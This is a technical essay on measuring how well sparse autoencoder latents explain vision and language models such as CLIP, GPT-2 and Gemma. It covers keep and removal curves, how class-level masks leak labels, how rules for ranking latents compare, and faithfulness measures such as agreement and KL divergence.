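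Researchers can avoid the problem by matching L0 before they compare designs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a closely matched pair for layer 11 of a larger CLIP model. Both dictionaries were trained with *k* = 20 and are 64 times as wide as the activation. The BatchTopK dictionary averages 22.9 active latents and explains 73.5% of the variance, while the Matryoshka dictionary averages 21.3 and explains 74.5%. If their keep curves differed, neither L0 nor reconstruction could easily explain the difference.

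### Variance explained on a name-tracking task

So far the link between strength and usefulness has been mostly theoretical. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured both in GPT-2, on the same kind of task as the sentence about Bilbo and Frodo, where the model has to name the person who receives an object.

Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents, of which 87 are active on average, on the layer 9 activation at the last token of 2,000 of these prompts. He then kept only some of the latents on 500 new prompts and measured how much of the variance the partial reconstruction explained. He plotted one curve for keeping the strongest latents on each prompt and another for keeping latents from a fixed list, chosen because they respond when a particular name is the right answer and hardly at all when the same person is the giver.

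| Latents kept | Strongest on each prompt | Name-selective list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 5 | | 11.1% |
| 10 | 84% | 21.2% |
| 15 | | 30.7% |
| 20 | 95% | |

Munigety concludes that the latents we can interpret capture a minority of what the activation encodes. But the comparison is uneven, because the prompts use 16 names and each of the fifteen name-selective latents is strong only when its own name is the answer. Most of them therefore contribute little to any one prompt. Each adds about 2% to the variance explained over the whole dataset. If each belongs to a different name, that is roughly a third of the variance on the prompts where it is strong, so one name latent may explain about as much of the variance on its own prompts as the single strongest latent does.

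The effect on the answer is smaller. Munigety measures the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, and it averages about 3.8. Deleting a name's latent lowers the margin on that name's prompts by about 0.7, or 18%. The ten latents he tested have similar average strengths, between 30 and 52, but their effects on the margin range from 0.30 for "Eve" to 1.16 for "Jane". Strength predicts a latent's effect poorly here, as we would expect if the latents differ in their alignment with the readout.

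Deleting all fifteen name-selective latents leaves 98.4% of the answers correct, so the model doesn't need them. The curves plot variance, not correct answers, so they don't show whether ten or twenty of the strongest latents would be enough. The steep rise is also partly due to the narrow data. All the prompts combine 16 names, seven places and seven objects in the same kind of sentence, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text would have far more to describe.

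### Training at one *k* and testing at another

TopK training optimizes the sum of *k* latents to match the activation, so the ten strongest need not come close on their own. Those ten may be small fragments, like the short strokes that Makhzani and Frey found at high *k*. This fits Wang and colleagues' TopK results on photographs of food, where lowering *k* from 32 to 24 raised accuracy at *n* = 10 but reduced it with all latents kept.

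Keeping more latents than the dictionary used in training causes a different problem. With *k* = 32, the latent that ranks 40th on a token is left out of that token's reconstruction during training, so its contribution there is never trained. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* lifted the limit and added latents in order of strength. For dictionaries trained with *k* = 32 and 64, reconstruction stopped improving shortly after those values. ReLU dictionaries kept improving as more latents were added, but were worse with few latents.

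Gao and colleagues proposed Multi-TopK, which adds up the reconstruction errors at more than one *k* during training. If $\hat{x}_{(k)}$ is the reconstruction from the *k* strongest latents, one version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}_{(k)}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(4k)}\rVert^2$$

The extra term trains the latents ranked between *k* and 4*k*, so reconstruction continues to improve beyond *k*, but it makes the error at *k* itself slightly larger. Because the term applies only to larger numbers of latents, it does little to improve a keep curve at *n* = 1 or 5.

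Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, covers small numbers too. The version in the CLIP study uses powers of two up to the number of latents in the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(k_i)}\rVert^2, \qquad k_i = 2^i$$

The latents in each reconstruction are a subset of those in the next, so a strong latent has to be useful both in a small group and in a large one. The researchers tried equal weights $\alpha_i$ and larger weights for the smaller groups. Other Matryoshka designs nest the dictionary itself, so that its first part has to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

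When the researchers kept only the few strongest latents, the Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed slightly less well than the TopK dictionary with *k* = 32, but they soon overtook it as more latents were kept. Beyond about ten latents, they also preserved nearest neighbours better than both that TopK dictionary and the ReLU ones. This is encouraging for classification with few latents, although the researchers measured reconstruction and neighbour preservation, not accuracy, as they varied the number of latents.

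The FVU of the complete Matryoshka dictionaries is less informative. With equal weights it is 0.002, lower than the weakly penalised ReLU dictionary's 0.004. But the Matryoshka dictionary is eight times as wide as the vector and about a quarter of its latents are active, so there are about two active latents for each dimension of the vector. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

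### When *k* is too low

Even if a smaller *k* improves the score with few latents, making it very small may not be best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that training with a very small *k* produces the wrong latents. When L0 is lower than the number of features present, the SAE mixes features that tend to occur together, because mixing reduces the reconstruction error.

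For example, suppose 40% of pictures show a dog on grass, 30% a dog alone and 30% grass alone. The dog and grass features have perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1. Our dictionary has two latents, and we may use only one per picture.

| Dictionary | Dog on grass (40%) | Dog alone (30%) | Grass alone (30%) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "grass" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
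| "Dog" and a half-and-half mixture | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The correct dictionary has the larger error, so training with *k* = 1 would move away from it. With *k* = 2, the correct dictionary would reconstruct every picture perfectly. Adding a third latent to the *k* = 1 dictionary wouldn't fix the problem, since the extra latent could stand for "dog on grass".

The mixture would also score well on a keep curve. On a picture of a dog on grass, that single latent conveys both features, while the correct dictionary needs two latents to do so. The wrong dictionary can therefore have both lower reconstruction error and higher accuracy at *n* = 1 than the correct one.

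CLIP dictionaries show signs of such mixing. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, among the most strongly active latents, fewer had a valid match to a concept name in TopK dictionaries than in Matryoshka ones. The paper suggests that strict sparsity creates composite features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a very large L0 also leads to mixed features. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 with 61 two-class tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they trained a classifier on every latent separately and kept the best result. They used each latent's value before the TopK rule, so *k* could affect the result only through training. The classifiers improved as *k* increased and then got worse, with poor results at *k* = 512, where the number of active latents is two thirds of the model's 768 dimensions.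 Reconstruction error would keep falling over that whole range, so past a certain point better reconstruction went with worse single-latent classifiers.

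## Why does accuracy sometimes rise when latents are removed?

In 22 of the 66 combinations of dictionary and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, CLIP was more accurate with 50 latents kept per class than with all 49,152. In ten of those cases, it was also more accurate than with its original activations. This is surprising because a partial reconstruction contains less than a full one, so we might expect every removed latent to reduce accuracy.

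Accuracy may rise because the removed latents were pushing CLIP towards wrong answers, and the mask filters them out. The mask itself may also push CLIP towards the right answer, because the experimenter used the image's label to choose it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger, but fairly simple experiments could.

### Where the gains occur

TopK accounts for ten of the 22 cases. Its accuracy is higher with 50 latents than with all of them on every dataset except the car models. On ImageNet, it scores 56.1% with 50 latents and 48.0% with all. The gap is largest for the TopK dictionary that Wang and colleagues retrained with *k* = 24, which scored 66.8% on food with 50 latents and 47.7% with all.

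Two of the remaining cases are on drawings. The other ten are on satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and textures, where all six dictionaries do better with 50 latents:

| Dictionary | Satellite, *n* = 50 | Satellite, all latents | Textures, *n* = 50 | Textures, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 39.8% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 41.6% |
| JumpReLU | 41.0% | 32.2% | 44.5% | 40.4% |
| Gated | 44.7% | 34.6% | 47.2% | 37.4% |
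| TopK | 47.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| BatchTopK | 45.3% | 31.3% | 49.0% | 41.0% |
| Sparsemax | 47.8% | 32.4% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Original accuracy | | 38.6% | | 44.8% |

With only the 50 strongest latents kept, all six dictionaries beat the original model's accuracy on satellite photographs, and four beat it on textures. With all latents kept, none beats it on any of the 11 datasets.

Part of each gain only recovers accuracy that the dictionary lost. On satellite photographs, the mask raises the sparsemax dictionary's accuracy by 15.4 points. The first 6.2 points bring it back to CLIP's own accuracy, and the other 9.2 raise it above that level. Filtering out the dictionary's mistakes could explain the first 6.2 points, but any explanation of the other 9.2 must also account for CLIP's mistakes.

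EuroSAT has only ten classes, and changing a class's list affects every image of that class. If the classes are about equally common, accuracy rises ten points when one class goes from always wrong to always right. This may be why sparsemax accuracy falls from 36.5% with five latents to 34.1% with ten, then rises to 47.8% with 50. The whole gain over CLIP could come from one class, but the published accuracies aren't broken down by class.

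### Removing latents that favour the wrong answer

According to Wang and colleagues, accuracy is higher with 50 latents than with the full dictionary because keeping only the strongest latents removes noise. They think the top latents capture clear visual patterns that help identify the object. They take the gains over CLIP as a sign that the latents generalise to images very different from the natural photographs used in training.

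Denoising is possible. In the picture of the cat on the lawn, the cat score was 3.8 and the dog score was 3, a margin of 0.8. The collar contributed 1 to the dog score, so dropping it lowers that score to 2 and widens the margin to 1.8. If the collar's strength had been 2, the dog score would have been 4 and the model would have answered "dog". Dropping the collar would then have corrected the model's own mistake.

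Latents don't have to favour the wrong class for their removal to help. Suppose that the kept latents give the right class a margin that averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1 across images. If the margin is normally distributed, the right class wins on 84.1% of images. The remaining latents add 0.2 to the average margin, so they do carry some information, but they also add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy with all latents is then

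$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 0.2}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}}\right) \approx 80.2\%$$

The extra latents lower accuracy by about four points because the network gives them too much weight. A classifier trained for the task would give them less weight and gain slightly from them, but the later layers of CLIP are frozen and can't make that adjustment.

CLIP is more likely to weight latents badly on satellite photographs than on everyday ones, and a dictionary trained on ImageNet may add further errors. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* reports that such a dictionary becomes unreliable as images become less like ImageNet. The signs include higher reconstruction error, lower accuracy after reconstruction and latents that are less selective for class. That work used CLIP models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, so the problem may be milder for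 the original CLIP. Dictionary errors would help explain why accuracy with all latents is below CLIP's own, and why a mask can recover some of the lost accuracy.

The gains for TopK depend on whether its limit of 32 active latents still applied during the test. If it did, the mask removed some of the strongest latents on each token, and on balance those latents were lowering accuracy. If Wang and colleagues lifted the limit, as their odd L0 figure might suggest, the full reconstruction would include hundreds of latents whose contributions to it were never trained. The mask would remove most of these, and the gain would come from correcting a fault in the test.

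Denoising can raise accuracy across a whole dataset only if the ranking rule drops harmful latents more often than helpful ones. Ranking latents by their number of active patches could do this. Few cats wear collars, so the collar latent would probably not make the list for cats. But it would be left out because the list is specific to cats, and the experimenter has to know that the picture shows a cat before using that list.

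### The same picture under a cat mask and a dog mask

Suppose the two-latent mask for cats keeps fur and ear, and the one for dogs keeps fur and collar. The answer for our picture then depends on which mask we apply. With the cat mask, the picture has a cat score of 3.8 and a dog score of 2, so the answer is "cat". With the dog mask, it has a cat score of 0.8 and a dog score of 3, so the answer is "dog".

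Now imagine a second picture, of a dog with pointed ears, that happens to produce exactly the same activation. The model can't tell the two pictures apart and calls both of them cats. If each picture receives the mask of its true class, both answers are correct:

| Picture | Latents kept | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | all | 3.8 | 3 | cat |
| Dog | all | 3.8 | 3 | cat (wrong) |
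| Cat | fur, ear | 3.8 | 2 | cat |
| Dog | fur, collar | 0.8 | 3 | dog |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. The two pictures have the same activation but different labels, so no classifier that sees only the activation could get both right. The improvement comes entirely from information about the labels, which the choice of mask passed to the network.

Using the labels to choose latents also distorts the removal curve. If we delete fur and ear from the cat picture, the collar is the only remaining latent that affects the scores, and the answer is "dog". If we delete fur and collar from the dog picture, the ear remains and the answer is "cat". Accuracy falls to 0%, which is worse than guessing. Choosing latents by the true class can therefore make them look both more sufficient and more necessary than they are.

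Keeping a class's top latents doesn't always convey the label, because two classes may have the same list or CLIP may not connect the latents with the class's name. In an example from Lim and colleagues, CLIP misclassified EuroSAT images of "herbaceous vegetation" with the class's top latents kept, while MaPLe, the adapted version of CLIP, classified them correctly from the same latents. On aircraft, no dictionary with 50 latents comes close to CLIP's own accuracy, perhaps because the lists for different airliners share latents for sky and runway.

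### Information carried by the mask

Tests of heatmaps have the same problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) studies tests in which an experimenter removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as important, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. In the paper's example task, an object is on either the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the experimenter blanks out that side. The new classifier can then find the answer from the position of the blank area. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

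To separate the two sources of information, they use mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the average number of bits that knowing *A* provides about *B*. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the image after masking. Then

$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{contents}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}$$

The left-hand side is all the class information that the classifier receives, and it sets upper and lower limits on the best accuracy a classifier can reach. The contents term is the class information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The mask term is the class information in the mask alone. The correction subtracts any class information in the mask that *x′* doesn't provide. If the experimenter fills the removed pixels with a value that occurs nowhere else, anyone can read the mask from the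 image, so the correction is zero.

We can apply the same equation to latents by taking *x′* to be the partial reconstruction. For the cat and dog with identical activations, the original activation provides no information about the class, but the partial reconstruction provides one bit. The mask term is 1, and the contents and correction terms are both 0.

Class-level masks are an extreme case. If every class has a different list of latents, the mask identifies the class, so the contents term is zero for every dictionary. The latents may still be informative, because the equation counts information held by both the mask and the contents under the mask term. Even an unmistakable picture of a hen would have a contents term of zero. Accuracy alone therefore can't show how much of the information came from the picture.

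With a mask chosen from the activation alone, the partial reconstruction can't contain more class information than the activation did:

$$I(\hat{x}_S; C) \le I(x; C)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a mask computed only from the activations cannot add information about the correct class. If accuracy rises under such a mask, it is because the frozen layers make better use of information that was already there, as in the denoising example. A mask chosen by class can add information about the class, so this limit does not apply to it.

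Two differences from the heatmap tests affect how strongly the labels leak. First, the mask is only partly visible in the reconstruction, because nearly all latents are zero on any given token and a removed latent looks the same as an inactive one. Second, Rong and colleagues assume a new classifier that can learn what each mask shape means, while CLIP can't learn anything during the test. CLIP doesn't need to, because the latents on the cat list already raise the cat score, whereas a network has to be trained to associate a blank area in a photograph with a class.

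### Which mask does a test image receive?

All of this matters only if each test image gets the mask of its true class. Lim and colleagues don't say how they assign a mask to a test image, and neither do Wang and colleagues.

The mask is by far the most likely to be chosen by the image's true class. Lim and colleagues' slides show how the predictions for images of one class change as the number of latents kept grows from 1 to the full dictionary, with the true class marked on the chart. The documentation for their code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, mentions loading ImageNet class by class, which would make it easy to apply one mask to all the images of a class, although counting active patches also requires loading the images this way. Any other rule would need an extra step, such as predicting the class first, and neither group mentions one. This is still an inference, so it is worth checking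 the line of code that selects the mask before relying on the accuracies.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Four changes to the mask would show how much of a gain depends on the label:

| Mask for each image | If the gain is denoising | If the gain comes from the label |
|---|---|---|
| The mask of a different class, chosen at random | The answer seldom becomes that class | The answer often becomes that class |
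| One mask that combines the lists of all classes | Much of the gain could remain | The gain disappears |
| The mask of the class that the model predicts | Some of the gain could remain | The gain disappears |
| The image's own strongest latents | Some of the gain could remain | The gain disappears |

Shuffling the masks measures the leak most directly. Accuracy would fall under either explanation, because an aerial photo of a river loses its river latents when it gets the motorway mask. It is more useful to compare how often CLIP answers "motorway" for the same images with and without that mask. In the cat example, the cat picture is classified as a dog when it gets the dog mask.

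The combined mask is the fairest test of denoising. For EuroSAT, it would keep at most 500 latents, 50 for each of the ten classes, and drop more than 48,000 others. It would remove latents that aren't typical of any class while treating every image alike. In the cat example, it would keep fur, ear and collar, and the model would again classify both pictures as cats. Some harmful latents would stay, however, because a latent that causes errors on rivers may be on the list for motorways. An accuracy gain under the combined mask would therefore be good evidence of denoising, but a loss would not rule out more selective denoising.

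With the mask of the predicted class, the procedure uses only the image, so any accuracy above CLIP's own would be a real improvement. But this mask tends to reinforce the model's first answer. For example, if the model calls a dog with pointed ears a cat, the image gets the cat mask, and the answer is "cat" again. The experimenter could avoid this by running every image under every class's mask and picking the class with the highest score under its own mask. This takes little compute for ten classes but a lot for a thousand.

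Lim and colleagues ran one related experiment, a dataset-level control that gives every image the same mask. It had much less effect than the class-level masks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because a single list of 50 latents offers far less variety than a thousand lists of 50. A combined mask would offer the same variety as the class-level masks. They ran this control only on ImageNet, and their charts for the other datasets, including satellite photographs and textures, use only class-level masks. Wang and colleagues report no shared or shuffled masks.

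*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) introduces Visual Sparse Steering, a method closely related to selecting latents without labels. It trains a TopK dictionary on CLIP activations without labels, strengthens the latents that are active on each test image, and uses the decoder to turn the change into a steering vector. The procedure never uses the true class, so an improvement in accuracy couldn't come from a leaked label. But the method strengthens latents and doesn't remove any, so it doesn't directly test the gains in a keep curve.

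Reconstructions that keep all latents, and so use no mask, provide some indirect evidence. They leave out the error term, so if that term were mostly noise, dropping it should help. CLIP's training loss did improve slightly in every case where Lim and colleagues used a sparsity penalty and a dictionary for layer 8 or 11, falling from 2.063 to 2.034 in one case at layer 8. But classification accuracy fell in PatchSAE and in all 66 of Wang and colleagues' combinations, which is evidence against denoising. Every gain over CLIP's own accuracy appeared under a class-level mask, so a leak is the more likely source of at least part of those gains. However, a latent outside the list may be noisier than the error term, and masking can also change the length of the activation, so only the direct experiments can show how large each effect is.

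### A faithful reconstruction repeats the model's mistakes

If the direct experiments showed that the gains were pure denoising, the gains would help anyone who wants a better classifier, but they wouldn't show that the dictionary is faithful. A faithful reconstruction preserves what the model uses, including what leads it to wrong answers. If CLIP misclassifies a river as a motorway, we would want to find the cause in the latents, and a reconstruction that corrects the error has lost that cause.

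Consider a model that classifies six out of ten images correctly, and three reconstructions of its activations:

| Effect of the reconstruction | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes no answers | 60% | 100% |
| Corrects two mistakes | 80% | 80% |
| Corrects three mistakes and makes three new ones | 60% | 40% |

Agreement is the share of images on which the model gives the same answer with the reconstruction as with the original activation. The most accurate reconstruction isn't the most faithful, and two reconstructions with the same accuracy can differ greatly in agreement.

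Accuracies alone put only loose limits on agreement. If the original accuracy is $A_0$ and the accuracy with *n* latents kept is $A_n$, then

$$\max(0,\; A_0 + A_n - 1) \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |A_0 - A_n|$$

The lower limit on agreement holds because two correct answers to the same image must match, and the upper limit holds because a correct answer can't match a wrong one. For the sparsemax dictionary with 50 latents on satellite photographs, where accuracy rises by nine points, agreement could be anything from 0% to about 91%. At least about 9% of the answers therefore changed, and many more may have. On pet breeds, where accuracy falls from 83.5% to 77.4%, agreement must be between 61% and 94%.

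Dividing the images by whether the original model was right would be more informative. For the images it got wrong, the experimenter can count how often the partial reconstruction repeats the mistake, corrects it or makes a different one. A faithful dictionary repeats most of the mistakes, whereas a mask that leaks the label corrects many of them. This comparison requires a record of the individual answers but no extra runs of the model.

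Agreement ignores changes in confidence that leave the top answer in place. The KL divergence includes them. If the model gives class *c* a probability $p_c$ with the original activation and $q_c$ with the reconstruction, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

A softmax converts the two scores in the cat example into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. With all latents kept, the probability of "cat" is 69%. Dropping the grass latent leaves it at 69%, so the divergence is 0. Dropping the collar latent raises it to 86%, for a divergence of about 0.09. The answer is "cat" each time, so neither removal lowers accuracy or agreement, even though dropping the collar latent changes the model's output probabilities.

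In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) used this measure to choose a dictionary for their work on selecting training images. They trained six dictionaries on layer 11 of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They spliced each dictionary's full reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and applied the same fixed ImageNet classifier to the outputs with and without the reconstruction.

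| Dictionary | Active latents per token | FVU | Mean KL divergence | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty | 6.8 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 51 points |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 16 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 9 points |
| TopK, *k* = 16 | 16.0 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 9 points |
| ReLU, weak penalty | 150.7 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 6 points |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 32 | 32.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 6 points |
| TopK, *k* = 32 | 32.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 6 points |

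The divergence and the loss of accuracy rank these dictionaries in almost the same order, because all six make the classifier worse. If a dictionary made the classifier better, the loss of accuracy would be negative, and the dictionary would look better than a perfect reconstruction. But the KL divergence can't be negative and is zero only when every probability is unchanged, so a corrected mistake would still count as a departure from the model. Zhang and colleagues kept all the latents, but an experimenter could plot the divergence against *n*. For CLIP, comparisons would have to use the same scaling from cosine similarities to probabilities, since a sharper scaling generally increases the divergence.

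Masks that don't depend on the label are still needed when using agreement or KL divergence. When the model is right, its answer is the true class, so the mask for that class pushes the reconstruction towards the answer the model already gave. On pet breeds, the model is right on more than four fifths of the images. Agreement would look high on those images even if much of the kept latents' effect came from the choice of mask.

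## How much depends on the ranking rule and on what replaces the deleted latents?

In one experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B, deleting ten latents lowered accuracy by 8 or 49 percentage points, depending on how the researchers chose the ten, with the same dictionary and questions in both cases. A curve of accuracy against *n* therefore depends on the ranking rule as well as the dictionary. It also depends on what value replaces the deleted latents and on whether the experimenter adds the error term back.

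### Five meanings of "strongest"

Researchers rank latents in at least five ways:

| Rule | What the rule measures |
|---|---|
| Size | The latent's average or largest strength |
| Frequency | The number of tokens, patches or images on which it is active |
| Size times length | Its strength multiplied by the length of its decoder direction |
| Effect | How much the output would change without it, usually estimated from a gradient |
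| Probe weight | Its weight in a classifier trained on the latents |

Ranking latents by strength alone can be arbitrary. In the picture of the cat on the lawn, grass has strength 10 and a direction of length 1. A dictionary that gave grass strength 2 and a direction of length 5 would produce exactly the same reconstruction, but grass would fall from first place to third. Ranking by strength times length removes the ambiguity. So does training the dictionary with all directions fixed at length 1, which makes the two rules identical.

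A probe's weights reflect the data it was trained on. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on lawns and most cats sit indoors, the probe will give grass a positive weight for "dog", even if grass has no effect on the network's own scores.

The effect of latent *i* on an output *F*, such as the margin between two classes, is approximately

$$\text{effect}_i \approx z_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = z_i\,\big(\nabla F(x)\cdot v_i\big)$$

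One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every latent, but measuring the effects directly takes a separate run for each latent. For a linear readout, the estimate is exact and equals the latent's contribution to the margin. In the cat picture, the contributions are 3 for ear, 0 for grass, −1 for collar and −1.2 for fur. The table shows the margin when we keep the first *n* latents under three rankings.

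| *n* | By size | By effect, ignoring sign | By effect, most helpful first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (grass) | 3 (ear) | 3 (ear) |
| 2 | −1.2 (+ fur) | 1.8 (+ fur) | 3 (+ grass) |
| 3 | 1.8 (+ ear) | 0.8 (+ collar) | 2 (+ collar) |
| 4 | 0.8 (+ collar) | 0.8 (+ grass) | 0.8 (+ fur) |

The dictionary needs three latents to get the right answer when they are ranked by size, but only one when they are ranked by effect. Putting the most helpful latents first also exaggerates the margin, which at *n* = 1 is almost four times the model's own. If "helpful" means helpful to the true class, this ranking leaks the label, as a class-level mask can. Measuring effects on the model's own answer avoids the leak but still biases the reconstruction towards that answer.

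### The same questions under two rankings

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the Gemma experiment in *Beyond Input Activations*, which introduced a gradient-based ranking called GradSAE. They used SQuAD, a set of passages with questions whose short answers appear in the text, and kept only the questions that the unmodified model answered correctly. The dictionary had about 131,000 latents and was attached to layer 9. For each question, they ranked the latents by either their strength or their strength times the gradient of the model's answer, averaged over the tokens. They then set the top latents to zero on all tokens.

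| Latents deleted | Exact answers, ranked by size | Exact answers, ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Deleting the lowest-ranked latents instead left at least 98% of the answers exact under both ranking rules. Of the roughly 51 latents with the largest average strength, only 18% were also among those with the largest effect.

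Ranking by size and ranking by effect seem to capture different information. For two questions about the same passage, the top lists by size shared 90% of their latents, while the lists by effect shared 50%. Size mostly reflects the passage, but the answer also depends on the question. The gap between the rules was much wider at layer 31, where deleting the longest lists left 69.5% of answers exact under size and 6.5% under effect. With a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, the gap was narrower, at 65.7% under size and 48.6% under effect.

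The gradient rule is meant to pick latents whose removal would change the answer, so we would expect it to produce a steeper fall in these removal curves. Shu and colleagues didn't measure keep curves, where its advantage could be smaller.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested predictions of how deleting a single latent changes the output, using four pairs of models and dictionaries. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was correct in 17% to 35%, probably in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when the deleted latent is active only on earlier tokens.

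In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical ranking, based on how latents vary with the output across prompts, put one latent first and another 23rd. Deleting the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while deleting the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, even though the first deletion changed the activation four times as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

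Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split when they used latents to steer a model's text towards a concept. Latents that track patterns in the input rarely had a clear effect on the output. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

### When the measured effect misleads

A gradient estimates the effect of deleting one latent while all the others stay, but a keep curve deletes nearly all of them at once. If ears and whiskers are each enough to identify a cat, deleting either latent alone can have almost no effect, so both can rank low even though the reconstruction fails when both are missing.

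One remedy is to choose the latents as a set. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that trains a mask over all the latents together, so that the ones it keeps reproduce the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. On every task reported, the trained mask recovered more performance with fewer latents than a gradient-based ranking did. On a task about Python dictionaries, the gradient ranking never recovered even half of the performance. A keep curve based on gradients can therefore understate what a small set of latents can do. However, a trained mask might find a combination that solves the task in a way the model doesn't. When the researchers checked for this by deleting the chosen latents from the full model, performance on verb agreement fell to chance.

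Measuring each deletion directly has a different weakness, which is that the top-ranked latents can be specific to one training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted each one. They then looked for close matches to the top 50 in a second dictionary, trained on the same data from a different random start. In the five worst-affected language models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 had no close match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

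The cause is that a few coordinates of the activation take very large values on some tokens, so a single direction can account for more than 90% of the variance. Each dictionary splits that direction among dozens of latents, whose other components cancel out. Deleting one latent breaks the cancellation and damages the output, even if the latent represents nothing. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents had a match. Keep curves for such models are probably affected too, since keeping some of these latents without the others also breaks the cancellation. Two Gemma models, in which the direction was less dominant, didn't show the problem.

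The result can also depend on the unit of measurement. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares the rarest latents of a trained dictionary with equally rare latents of a random one. The trained latents had a smaller raw effect on the output but a larger effect per unit of change to the activation.

Ranking rules can disagree even when they all estimate effects on the output. Li and Subramani selected neurons for the same tasks using two methods, one based on gradients and one that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Only 16% of the neurons selected by at least one method were selected by both.

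### Latents near the cutoff

A slight change in the input can move latents near the top-*n* cutoff into or out of the list. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this at the cutoff built into TopK dictionaries. They averaged the activations of a text and, separately, of a paraphrase, encoded each average, and checked which of the original's active latents were still active for the paraphrase.

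In a GPT-2 dictionary with 12,288 latents and *k* = 128, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out of the top 128, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. One latent ranked 128th on the original sentence, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th on a paraphrase.

Rare latents, active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, were the least stable. On average they stayed active in 65% of cases with *k* = 32, 59% with *k* = 64 and 50% with *k* = 128, and dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as *k* rose, so the dictionary with the lowest error had the least stable rare latents. Rare latents were much more stable in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where they stayed active in 93% of cases even with *k* = 128.

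A test that makes a new list of the strongest latents for each input adds a cutoff at *n* to the dictionary's own cutoff at *k*. Suppose the three strongest latents have strengths of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. The list for *n* = 1 is stable, but a small change in wording or lighting could swap the second and third latents, which would change half of the list for *n* = 2. Both latents may be far above the dictionary's cutoff, so we can't infer from results at *k* how often such swaps happen at *n*.

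Swaps may not change the average accuracy, because some will correct wrong answers and others will make right answers wrong. But they make a single input's list weak evidence about why the model gave its answer. Running the test on paraphrases, or on slightly cropped images, would show how often the list and the answer change. Class-level masks should be more stable because they pool counts from many images.

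### What deletion does to the later layers

Setting latents to zero also shortens the activation. If we keep only fur and ear in the cat picture, the activation's length falls from 11.2 to 5. A transformer layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, so fur and ear enter the next layer's computation at 2.2 times their usual size. The layer then adds its output to the activation as it was before rescaling. An output of length 5 would normally be less than half as long as the activation, but now the two are equally long. Later layers therefore receive a mixture that may never have occurred in training, and this, rather than missing information, may cause some of the wrong answers.

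The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ makes this worse because the test never deletes it. Suppose it has length 5 and is perpendicular to the four latents. The offset is 41% as long as the whole activation when all four latents are kept, and 71% as long when only fur and ear are kept, so its pull towards the default answer grows.

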